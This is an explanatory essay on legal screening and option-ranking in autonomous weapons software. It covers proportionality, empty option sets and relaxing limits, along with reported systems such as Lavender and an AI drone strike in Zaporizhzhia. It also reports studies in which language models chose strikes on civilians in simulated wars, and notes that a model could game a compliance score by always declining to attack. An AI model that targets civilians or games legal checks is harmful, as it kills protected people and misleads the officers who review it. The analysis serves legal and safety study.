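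Choosing the least harmful attack that meets a required advantage fits the treaty better, because both comparative duties concern how to achieve a given military aim with less harm. However, this rule gives no credit for exceeding the requirement. With a requirement of 7, it would choose (7.6, 1) over (15, 1.1), giving up almost half the advantage to avoid a tenth of a unit of harm. A commander could reasonably argue that such a precaution is not feasible. The rule is also sensitive to small differences in advantage near the requirement. With a requirement of 8.5, Y falls short by 0.1, so the program picks X, which does 50% more harm. If no attack meets the requirement, the program needs a separate rule for what to do next.

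The designer must also decide whose harm to count. The study group agreed that excessive incidental harm to wounded combatants or military medical staff makes an attack unlawful, even though the proportionality rule mentions only civilians. It cited the US Defense Department's manual for the opposite view. A program that counts only civilians might rank an attack that kills three army medics above one that kills a single civilian.

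The fourth rule makes the fewest assumptions. It removes an attack if another is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Without the allowance for ties, (8, 2) would survive beside (8, 1). If staff added an attack of (8, 3.5), the rule would remove it, since Y offers more advantage and less harm. It removes none of the original four, because among them more advantage always comes with more harm.

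The person who receives those four options still has to apply the law. The screen should therefore show how much extra harm each gain in advantage would bring, and warn that Article 57(3) may rule out W. The fourth rule suits decision-support software or planning before launch. An autonomous weapon that has lost contact with its operators cannot show anyone the list, so it needs a rule that selects a single option.

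For such a weapon, the least objectionable combination is to remove the beaten attacks, apply a requirement that the commander set in advance, and choose the least harmful attack that remains. While a link exists, the weapon could refer a case to a person when a little more harm would bring a much greater advantage. Advantage ranking would then decide only between attacks that would do equal harm. If C met the commander's requirement, this combination would also settle the earlier tie between B and C, whose ratios were equal, in favour of C, which is less harmful.

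## What should happen when no option passes

If the permitted set is empty, the weapon may not attack. Arkin's governor handles this case with its null response, and the five-option example showed that the tests can empty the set when they run in parallel. What should happen next depends on why the set is empty. Some causes call for waiting, some call for better information, and one requires a programmer.

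### Five causes of an empty set

| Cause | What the record shows | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Every available attack is unlawful | Each option fails a legal test on well-established facts | Hold fire unless the facts change |
| Lawful attacks achieve too little | At least one option fails only the commander's goals | The commander accepts less or gives up the attack |
| The software never proposed a lawful attack | The options fail for a shared reason, such as the hour | Search for different options |
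| The facts are too doubtful | Options fail because the target's status is uncertain | Gather information |
| The tests conflict | Options pass every test that concerns them alone, but comparisons remove them all | Correct the software and hold fire meanwhile |

Staff who see only the message "no lawful option" have to guess which of these has happened. Suppose a weapon has three possible attacks. The first would cause too much harm for its advantage, the second would achieve less than the commander wants, and the target of the third is a lorry that may be carrying wounded soldiers. Raising the limit on harm would allow only the first attack, the one the law forbids. The second needs a decision from the commander, and the third needs a better look at the lorry.

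The system should record every test that each option failed, with the figures behind each failure. Stopping at the first failure would be slightly faster, but staff might then spend an hour finding a way to reduce the harm from an attack, only to learn that the attack also uses a banned munition. The design by Zurek and colleagues would make a full record easy to produce, because each legal test has its own module with clear inputs and outputs. They want attacks to be traceable so that people can review them afterwards. A decision not to attack needs the same record, especially if soldiers died while the weapon did not fire.

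Software can detect a conflict between tests automatically. The two comparative duties only choose between attacks, so they cannot rule out all of them. If at least one option passes every test that concerns it alone, a correct comparison must leave at least one option, unless the better attack belongs to another unit. If no options remain and that exception doesn't apply, it is a sign of a programming error.

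Designers can look for such errors before anyone uses the weapon. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes model checking, in which software works through every possible run of a program to see whether a stated property always holds. In one project, Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues gave a robot's decision module two or three possible tasks and every combination of rankings between them. A weapon with three options and three single-option tests has only 512 combinations of passes and failures, although the check would also have to cover the different ways the options could rank by harm and advantage. The check should confirm that the weapon never attacks when no option passes, and that comparisons between options never eliminate every option that passed the single-option tests.

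Dennis and Fisher also describe a program that applied its rules correctly but ruled out the obvious action. It ran a smart home according to the principle of double effect, under which a bad effect may not be the means to a good one. During a fire at night, the program had to switch on the lights so that people could see their way out. But the developers had given the lights a small negative score for the electricity they use, so the lights counted as a bad effect that made the escape possible, and the program ruled out evacuating the house. The developers could not at first agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards keeping the rule and correcting the model, so that electricity use becomes a later consequence of the lights and not a step in the escape. They doubt that asking people to approve the rules beforehand would have caught the mistake.

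### Military necessity

When every attack really is unlawful, the usual argument for going ahead is military necessity. Courts rejected that argument after the Second World War. In the Hostages case of 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg held that necessity does not justify breaking a positive rule of the law of war. Yet the same tribunal acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating the Norwegian region of Finnmark. He could rely on necessity only because the rule on destroying enemy property makes an exception for the imperative demands of war. The tribunal accepted that he had honestly judged the destruction necessary on the information he had.

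The British military manual describes as obsolete the argument that necessity can excuse departing from the law, because the modern rules already take full account of necessity. The US Defense Department's manual takes the same position. In a proportionality test, for example, the attacker already weighs military advantage against expected civilian harm. A designer who let an important target override a failed test would count the target's importance twice, much as Arkin's prototype did at its highest grade of necessity.

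In 1945 a British court tried Heinz Eck, a German submarine commander who had sunk the steamer *Peleus* and whose crew had then fired on the wreckage and the survivors' rafts. Eck argued that he had to remove the traces because aircraft would otherwise find his boat and kill his crew. The court convicted him. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, left open whether killing an unarmed person to save one's own life could ever be justified, but pointed out that Eck had stayed for about five hours when he could have sailed away. A program that lists only attacks would also leave out the option of leaving.

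### Defensive weapons and self-defence

Holding fire can also lead to deaths. Suppose a warship with a crew of 200 detects an incoming missile, and debris from an interception would probably kill three people on a nearby ferry. If the software counts only the enemy's loss of one missile as the military advantage, the interception will fail the proportionality test. It should pass, because the advantage also includes saving the ship. Australia and New Zealand declared when they ratified the Protocol that military advantage includes the security of the attacking forces. Many apparent dilemmas of this kind arise because the score leaves out what the weapon is defending.

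Missile defence over a city is less clear. If a rocket would kill twenty civilians and the debris from intercepting it would kill one, almost everyone would want the interception. But lawyers disagree about whether saving one's own civilians is a *military* advantage. A designer could count it as one, or could subtract the deaths prevented from the deaths caused. Either rule would permit the interception, but software with neither would block it, so the designer has to decide in advance.

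In other cases, a correct score still leads to a terrible result. Suppose a gunman in a dense crowd fires on soldiers at a checkpoint, and the only weapon that could stop him would kill dozens of bystanders. If that harm would be excessive, the soldiers must not use the weapon, even if some of them will die. They can take cover, withdraw or wait for a clear shot.

Self-defence does not remove this limit. Article 49 of the Protocol covers acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence", so a defensive strike has to pass the same tests as any other attack. The ICTY appeals chamber held in 2008 that it is legally irrelevant whether an attack is defensive. A state's right of self-defence under the UN Charter concerns whether it may use force at all, which is separate from how it fights.

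Individuals have a narrower defence in criminal law. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court can excuse a person who acts reasonably and proportionately against an imminent and unlawful use of force, but taking part in a defensive operation is not enough by itself. This defence suits someone under fire much better than someone who wrote an exception into software months earlier. It also excuses the person without making the attack lawful. An unmanned weapon has nobody aboard, so if nobody else is in danger, holding fire risks only equipment.

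The strongest authority for an exception is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court found that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not conclude definitively whether their use would be lawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's very survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, and the president's casting vote decided it. Three judges voted against it because they thought nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances.

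The finding leaves a question open but does not create a permission. The same opinion states that force which is proportionate as self-defence must still comply with humanitarian law. Even if the exception exists, it could not serve as a useful test for a weapon, because a drone above a road cannot establish that a state is about to cease to exist. A government would have to make that judgement, and the great majority of targeting decisions do not involve a threat to a state's survival.

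### Waiting, searching and asking

Holding fire is the default, and the weapon can combine it with other responses, the simplest of which is to wait. An attack that fails legal screening at noon may pass at night, when a workshop is empty. Repeating the tests, as in the targeting cycle, can cancel an attack, but it can also show that a forbidden attack has become lawful.

But frequent retesting is risky when the estimates contain random errors. In an earlier example, an unlawful attack passed by mistake about once in fifteen times. If the software retests that attack ten times, with a fresh error each time, the attack has about a 50% chance of passing at least once. The software should therefore reconsider a rejected attack only when it has new information, and combine that information with earlier estimates. Tests that could stop an attack can run as often as the computer allows, because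 an error there leads to restraint.

A wider search helps when the original list was too narrow. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built such a search into Ethan, a programming language for the software that controls an unmanned civilian aircraft. When the aircraft has no plan left, or its plan isn't working, the software calls a separate planner to get new ones. The planner marks each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the software does not retry plans that have already failed. In their prototype, the planner returned routes that the researchers had written by hand, so the prototype showed how to use new options but not how to find them. A weapon's new options would have to pass every test the old ones faced, and a longer list increases the chance that an error lets an unlawful attack through.

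The search should include means that kill nobody, such as smoke, a warning, jamming, or following the target until it leaves the crowd. These need their own legal check. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids riot-control agents as a method of warfare, a 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and jamming might cut off an ambulance's radio.

The weapon can also refer the case to a person, who may know that the lorry is carrying ammunition, lower the commander's goals, or notice that the advantage score leaves out the warship. The weapon's limit may also be stricter than the law, perhaps because a commander set it for the worst moment of a long mission. An officer with the right authority can then reassess the attack and find it proportionate. In all these cases, the attack was lawful on the true facts or failed only a test that the law does not require.

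An officer's approval cannot make an unlawful attack lawful, because the rules concern the target, the harm and the advantage, and approval changes none of them. A screen with only an "approve" button is therefore misleading, because it implies that the attack needs only permission. The message to the officer should state which test failed and prompt the officer to identify information that would change the result.

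Officers can also approve too readily. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a general legal control system for AI agents, including military ones, in which some acts need a named person's approval. The agent cannot suppress or bypass a referral for approval, and each approval covers only the exact act the person saw. If there are too many referrals, the system narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. They accept that the system cannot control the quality of each person's judgement. Their proposal is untested, and they leave its application to lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

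### When communications fail

Without a communications link, the weapon cannot refer a case to a person, so it must keep refusing to attack in any case that needs a person's decision. It must not treat silence as consent. A program that asked for approval and attacked after thirty seconds without an answer could attack because its radio was broken.

The weapon can still wait, retest or look for other options within its existing limits. In the proposal by Blycha and colleagues, staff load the mission's area, period and target classes before launch. A separate control on the device enforces these limits, even without a communications link, and the device has no authority to act outside them. Their example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, where planners expect to lose contact.

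### Choosing the least bad plan

Other branches of robotics handle this situation differently. If every plan breaks a rule, the robot takes the one that breaks the least important rules. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues developed a version that they could check mathematically in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) summarises the proof that the software carries out a plan it has identified as unethical only when it has no ethical plan, and that it then takes the "least unethical" one available.

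The method starts with a ranked list of concerns. For an aircraft, harming people might be the gravest, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. Given two plans, the software prefers the one whose worst violation is less serious. If their worst violations are equally serious, it compares the number of violations at each rank, starting with the gravest.

In one scenario that Dennis and colleagues programmed, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. Turning either way may damage the aircraft, and it may also hit the runway lights if it turns left or a member of staff if it turns right. If it continues straight ahead, it may hit an aircraft with people on board. The software turns left, which is sensible because the aircraft will keep rolling whatever the software does, so taking no action risks hitting the other aircraft.

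The ranking has to be right, however, because reversing one column of figures can change the aircraft's course. In the published code for this scenario, the numbers are the reverse of those in the text. Under the paper's own definition, the aircraft would then fly straight ahead into the occupied one. This is probably a printing error, since the text reports a left turn.

Least-violating planning, a related technique, applies the same idea to routes. A self-driving car may have to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry. The planner considers only routes that reach the destination, scores each by how much it breaks the traffic rules and picks the one with the lowest score. A weapon must instead keep to the legal rules, even if that means not achieving its goal.

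Suppose a weapon has two attacks on its list and both are disproportionate. One has an expected harm of 6 against a limit of 4.5, and the other 12 against a limit of 5. A least-bad method that considers only these two will choose the first, although it is unlawful. If the designer adds "do not attack" as a third plan, that plan violates nothing, because humanitarian law never obliges anyone to attack. The method will then choose it whenever all the other plans break a rule, which is the same result as Arkin's veto.

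A designer could avoid this by also counting a failed mission, or the death of friendly soldiers, as a violation. But the method by Dennis and colleagues records only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly, so ranking friendly and civilian deaths in either order would not reproduce the proportionality rule. If friendly deaths ranked above civilian deaths, the weapon would kill any number of civilians to save one soldier. If civilian deaths ranked higher, it would let a whole unit die to avoid killing one bystander, although the law permits some incidental harm.

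The researchers did not design the method for weapons. Their earlier paper assumes a purely civilian setting, and *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the 2016 system was for exceptional circumstances, after ordinary plans had run out. Dennis and Fisher say the method is suitable because the aircraft must select a plan in any situation. An armed drone with a failing engine must also select a plan, because it has to come down somewhere. It could use a least-bad ranking to choose a landing place while its weapons stayed off.

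### A mission plan with a third branch

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California and the company Raytheon provide for a legal or ethical obstacle in the mission plan itself. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, represent a mission as a chart of goals with three possible exits from each goal:

- The "succeed" exit usually leads to the next goal.
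- The "fail" exit is for a final, irrecoverable failure and often leads to aborting the mission or recovering the vehicle. After a temporary problem, such as an engine that doesn't start first time, the robot stays with its current goal.
- The "constraint" exit is for a goal that has become incompatible with an ethical constraint, and often leads to a different goal from the one after a failure.

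A plan with only the first two exits would not distinguish between an action the robot is unable to take and one it is not allowed to take. Suppose a robot boat is ordered to disable an enemy vessel, and its plan is to use a more powerful weapon if the first attempt fails. If civilians come alongside and the software records the blocked attack as a failure, the boat switches to the more powerful weapon. With a separate constraint exit, it can follow the vessel at a distance and report instead.

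A constraint can also require the robot to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force. Staff have to specify where the constraint exit leads, so they must decide before launch what the robot will do when it may not attack. Brutzman and colleagues convert the chart into formal logic so software can check that no run of the mission breaks a constraint and that at least one run could achieve the goals. If no run could achieve them lawfully, staff learn this while they can still change the plan. A mission that could loop needs a time limit so that it always ends.

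The proof covers the plan but not the robot's perception. Brutzman and colleagues assume that the robot can recognise when it is about to break a constraint, and they leave the exact conditions for a violation outside the model. If the boat does not detect the civilians alongside, it will not take the third exit.

### Relaxing the limits until something passes

Staff who face an empty set may be tempted to adjust the settings. Suppose the best remaining attack has an advantage of 9 and a harm of 6, a ratio of about 0.67, and *p* is 0.5. If the software raises *p* by 10% whenever nothing passes, the attack passes after the fourth increase, when *p* reaches about 0.73. Each increase looks small, but with enough of them any attack with some advantage would pass. The loop always ends with the attack whose ratio is lowest, so it is a form of least-bad planning.

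Locking *p* alone does not solve the problem, because raising the advantage score from 9 to 12 would also let the attack through. Lowering the harm estimate would do the same, and weakening the standard of certainty could let through an attack that failed because of doubt about its target.

Lowering the commander's goals is different, because the goals test is not a legal one. Accepting a smaller military gain may allow a less harmful attack, but any attack must still offer a definite military advantage and pass every legal test. If the goals include a minimum civilian score, it should be harder to lower than the other goals, because lowering it allows more harm.

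The most useful safeguard is to let software tighten limits but never loosen them. Blycha and colleagues apply this to the part of their system that learns from past approvals. It can narrow an agent's authority or demand another approval, but only an authorised person can widen that authority. However, it can also propose a wider rule when a person consistently approves a type of act. If the person approved those acts out of fatigue, adopting the rule would turn a bad habit into a standing permission. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes ethical checks throughout an AI system's development. It includes priorities that people can configure and explanations of how the system resolved each conflict. The explanations would help reviewers notice a change, but a configurable priority still needs a rule about who may change it and when.

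For a weapon, commanders should set *p* before they see the options and keep it unchanged for the mission. Staff should be able to change an estimate of harm or advantage only by citing new information, and an officer outside the team that wants the attack should approve the change. The software should then rerun every test on every option, since a corrected estimate may also reveal a less harmful attack. Reviewers could use a log of the cases where no option passed, and of later changes, to check whether estimates of advantage tend to rise just after a refusal.

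Developers also need test cases in which the correct answer is to hold fire. If every exercise contains a lawful attack, they will treat each empty set of options as a defect and adjust the settings until the software always returns an option. Commanders can create the same pressure in the field if they judge a weapon by how often it fires.

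## What systems in use and recent tests show

Public accounts of targeting software in Gaza, American planning systems and a drone strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 each describe part of what the published designs do. None describes a system that tests every option for legality and then ranks the permitted ones by military advantage. Researchers have also tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on choosing targets and applying the law.

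### Lavender and the casualty limits in Gaza

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, software that the Israeli military reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Common Dreams, the journalist Yuval Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had been involved in using AI to generate targets. An earlier system, the Gospel or Habsora, marked buildings. The Conversation reports that another system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a person marked by Lavender came home.

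Lavender reportedly scored people by how likely they were to be militants. A score like this concerns distinction because it estimates a person's status. It works as a legal screen once somebody chooses the score above which a person counts as a target. It is not advantage ranking, because it doesn't estimate what attacking that person would achieve.

The officers' most serious allegation is about human review. In the AI Incident Database's copy of the investigation, one officer says that staff often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Staff reportedly did this despite knowing that about 10% of the marks were errors and that some of the people marked had only a loose connection to a militant group or none.

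Checking a target's sex would catch few of those errors. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. If all the real militants are men, the check removes the 20 women and leaves 80 errors among 980 people, or about 8%. A slower review might catch more, but it would use up much of the time the software saves. One person could review 1,000 names in under six hours at 20 seconds each, but would need about 167 hours at ten minutes each.

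The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said that its analysts must verify targets independently. Its denial contradicts the unnamed officers' account of what Lavender is. The two accounts of how targets were reviewed may be compatible, because the military was describing what its rules require and the officers were describing what they said happened. Later coverage sometimes attributes the officers' claims to the military. Gault (2026), for example, writes in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* that the Israeli military told journalists it had not thoroughly vetted Lavender's lists, but that claim comes from the officers and is not an official admission.

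*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a separate New York Times investigation published in December, reports that Israel's military leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas-led attack. The order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to select or vet targets.

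| Reported limit | What it depended on | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 20 civilians | The target was a junior operative | Officers who spoke to +972 |
| More than 100 civilians | The target was a senior official | Officers who spoke to +972 |
| Up to 20 civilians | The approving officer was of middle rank | The New York Times |

Fortune (2024) relays the figure for junior operatives, and Common Dreams relays the one for senior officials. These limits depended on the target's rank, so they resemble the price tags that Zając proposes for autonomous weapons. The limit in the Times depended instead on the officer's rank and is closer to the old American cut-off value, which determined who had to approve a strike. In principle, an officer authorized to risk 20 lives must still decide whether the particular target justifies it. If reviews really took 20 seconds, officers can hardly have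 done much weighing before they decided.

According to Country News, the military acknowledged that its rules of engagement changed after 7 October, but said that its forces had consistently used means and methods that "adhere to the rules of law". This acknowledgement does not confirm the officers' figures, or that anyone treated a limit as permission to kill that many people.

If the claimed error rate is right, it also reduces the harm a strike could justify. Suppose killing a militant has an advantage of 10 and *p* is 0.5, which allows five expected civilian deaths. If one mark in ten is wrong, the expected advantage falls to 9 and the limit to 4.5, so a strike expected to kill five bystanders exceeds it. The rule of distinction is stricter, because an average error rate does not establish whether a particular person is a militant, and Article 50(1) treats a person whose status is in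 doubt as a civilian.

The effect of a casualty limit also depends on the estimate that staff compare with it. Nukta reports that The Times found the military used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians. If such a model predicted half the true number of deaths, a limit of 20 would in practice allow 40.

Nukta reports that the October order allowed attacks on rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours, whereas previously they could be attacked only when alone outside. The officers who spoke to +972 said that the army systematically attacked people at home, usually at night. The published designs would treat strikes at home and in the street as separate options with very different expected harm, much like the day and night attacks on the depot. If a strike in the street was feasible and offered a similar advantage, the duty to minimise harm favoured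 it, even when the expected deaths at home were within the casualty limit. Outsiders cannot tell how often such a strike was feasible.

The investigations give good reason to doubt that a human approval step guarantees human judgement. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Gault that people trust such systems more when they are tired, stressed and in a hurry, conditions that soldiers face in war. But the evidence includes no comparison with officers who worked without the software, so it cannot separate Lavender's effect from that of looser rules. Officers told to approve more strikes more quickly might have made many of the same mistakes with paper files.

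### Maven and American planning software

The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and helps staff detect threats and coordinate attacks. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) includes a survey of American contracts up to mid-2025, drawn from procurement databases, trade journalism and company statements, which lists a May 2024 award for Maven to the software company Palantir. Drinkall marks Maven's use of language models as "inferred", but in the main text names Maven among systems that use them to suggest courses of action. It is safer to treat Maven's use of language models in that period as inferred.

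The evidence is stronger for other programmes. Defense LLaMA, Scale AI's adaptation of Meta's model, generates courses of action and analyses adversaries. Thunderforge, which began in March 2025, is meant to draft operational plans and orders and test them in automated wargames, with human oversight. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to Anthropic, Google and xAI for systems whose purposes, according to Drinkall, include planning and targeting.

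Drinkall's descriptions mention neither a test of legality nor a ranking by military advantage. But they come from contracts and announcements, which record what a government bought and why, but not what an officer sees on the screen. The official statements from 2026 that Gault reports are even more general. The US military presents itself as an "AI-first" force, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian to guide future autonomous weapons.

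Even if a report that Maven ranks targets by priority were confirmed, it would still be unclear what the ranking measures. It could be military value, urgency, ease of attack or confidence that the target is what it appears to be. A list sorted by confidence would put a clearly visible lorry above a probable headquarters, and an officer who mistook it for a ranking by military advantage would attack the lorry first. The term "automated legal assessment" is just as ambiguous, since it could mean judging proportionality or the far simpler task of checking whether a building is on a no-strike list.

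### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. A New York Times investigation, summarised in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), attributed the choice of target to software. Other outlets relied on the same investigation, so their reports do not independently confirm its finding.

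Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that operators sent the drone towards the petrol station. Onboard software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, then reportedly chose the exact point to strike. Before reaching that point, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

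Ukrainian air-defence officials said that the drone flew in a group of about six and that none of them emitted radio traffic. Specialists found no antennas for remote control. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that missing antennas alone would not prove that software chose the target, because the drone could have been following a route set before launch.

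The code was better evidence, because the computers recovered from this attack and from intact test drones were unencrypted and investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and the classes of object the drones were trained to attack. A drone flying to a fixed point would not need those classes. The code shows what the software was built to do, but the published accounts mention no record of the choice it made in the last seconds of this flight.

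Most of these findings come from Ukrainian commanders and specialists, who have an interest in the conclusion, but some of the physical evidence has outside support. The newspaper's reporters saw two unexploded drones from earlier attacks, and the American manufacturer confirmed that the computers in the photographs were its products. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that if the findings hold, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

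The label "fully autonomous" in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) fits the last stage of the flight better than the whole attack. People had picked the station, which left the software a narrower choice than a weapon searching a whole district would have. The drone still counts as an autonomous weapon if its software made that choice.

A class such as "propane tank" is a poor legal test. Unlike a battle tank, a propane tank is not military by nature. Whether it is a military objective depends on who uses the fuel and what destroying the tank would achieve, and a camera can detect neither. Rzeczpospolita reports that, according to local services, the drones' targets included petrol stations and fuel distributors as well as military sites. If the people who sent this drone had established that the station supplied Russia's enemy, the recognition software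 would only have been carrying out their decision. Nothing in the reported code could have made up for a failure to establish this. The accounts describe no step for estimating harm to people nearby.

The deaths resulted from a failure in flight, and a screening program could easily leave such failures out of its estimate of harm. Suppose a strike on an isolated tank would harm nobody if it succeeded, but one attempt in ten hits a building on the way and kills three people. The expected harm is 0.3 deaths per attempt. A program that counted only the people around the tank would estimate it at zero.

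Ukraine has also tested such weapons. In many earlier drones, an operator chose the target and software only guided the final approach. But Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine had tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware also reports that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

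### Language models in simulated conflicts

Drinkall tested three language models that were publicly available at the time: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six fictional countries in a war that began with a surprise attack and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, every country could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. A separate component, which Drinkall calls the "world model", had its own instructions and summarised the consequences after each turn.

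Each model went through 30 simulations, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. The instructions told the model to treat its decisions as if they affected real people but did not mention the law.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Chance of a civilian strike per turn, turns 1–4 | The same, turns 10–14 |
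|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 | 0.8% | 16.0% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 0.0% | 12.7% |

All three models chose strikes that plainly breach distinction, and did so more often as the war went on. The differences between the models are less certain than they appear in the table. For the number of civilian strikes, only the gap between Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The region made no significant difference to that number.

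Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions. Six countries could each take three actions on each of 14 turns, for a maximum of 252 per simulation, so even LLaMA-3.1's average of 3.47 civilian strikes was less than 2% of the maximum. Yet two-thirds of its simulations contained at least one civilian strike. A test of a single decision could easily have missed the problem, which supports Drinkall's choice of long simulations.

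Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian strike a harm score equal to the average number of civilians killed in three of the deadliest recorded attacks on that type of target between 2015 and 2024. The scores run from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average score of the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

This average is a weak measure of restraint because extra attacks can lower it. A model that bombs only a hospital, which scores 210, has an average of 210. If it also bombs ten bridges, its average falls to about 24, although it has done more harm. The scores are also inconsistent between the main text and the appendix. The main text gives a refugee camp 86 and a commercial airport 64, while the appendix gives the camp 64 and lists a school at 86 instead of the airport. The counts of civilian strikes are a better measure because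 they do not depend on these scores.

The experiment shows how models behave without legal screening. The list grouped strikes by type of target, so a few lines of code could have deleted the five civilian entries and prevented those strikes. This supports using explicit prohibitions, like those in Arkin's governor, over trusting a model to follow the law unprompted. But targets outside a simulation do not come correctly labelled, and removing the civilian strikes would still leave about 15 dual-use strikes per simulation. Each of these requires a judgement about the target's current military use and the harm the strike would cause.

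Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, that the scenario heavily simplifies war, and that forces would probably adapt a model before using it. The study also had no human players for comparison. Drinkall cites an earlier wargame by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models and national security experts differed in how aggressive they were and how readily they suggested using autonomous weapons, but that wargame did not use Drinkall's measures of civilian targeting.

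### Tests from 2026

Two newer studies make the law part of the test. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies the conditions under which models work, so it would be unhelpful to read it only as a ranking of models.

Li and colleagues tested nine models on 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The scenarios include human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings, and experts in military law annotated each one. The team then repeated the test with missing or contradictory intelligence, with tighter time limits, and with smaller models of the kind that could run on a device in the field.

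The small models did worst, with legal violation rates approaching 70%, while the leading commercial models mostly complied. Compressing a model to save memory also made it perform much worse, as did removing information. This complicates the idea of building legal judgement into a weapon, because a weapon that loses its communications link can use only the software it carries. It would probably have to rely on a small model and incomplete information when it most needs to apply the law alone.

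In one experiment, asking the models to write out their reasoning before recommending an action reduced violations. In Drinkall's experiment, the models also had to give reasons, in fewer than 30 words, and still chose civilian targets. The experiments differ too much to show whether longer reasoning would have prevented that.

Li and colleagues measure separately how often a model complies with the law and how often it names the legal constraint that applies. This helps human review, because an officer has nothing to check when a model complies without naming the constraint. A model could comply simply by always advising against attack, so the compliance score should be read alongside the study's separate measure of tactical quality. In proportionality cases, a high score may mean only that a model's answers match those of the particular experts who annotated the scenarios, given how widely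 experts disagreed in the experiment by Statman and colleagues.

Memorisation may also explain part of the gap between commercial and open models. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised from historical databases, but their more rigorous check requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so they could apply it only to open models. A commercial model that had memorised the outcome of a real battle might appear to reason about it better than it does.

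*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests 21 commercial and open models on 519 prompts drawn from American military documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. It measures how accurately the models answer and how often they refuse. The models varied substantially in how well they followed these rules, and the study reports systematic failures.

Because the prompts mix law with policy, a model could score badly by misreading an ethics regulation unrelated to targeting, or score well despite mistakes about proportionality. Refusals are also ambiguous, because the law requires refusing to plan an attack on a hospital, but refusing to explain why the attack would be unlawful leaves an officer without help. A model that answers legal questions correctly may still choose badly when nobody asks it one, which was the situation in Drinkall's simulations.
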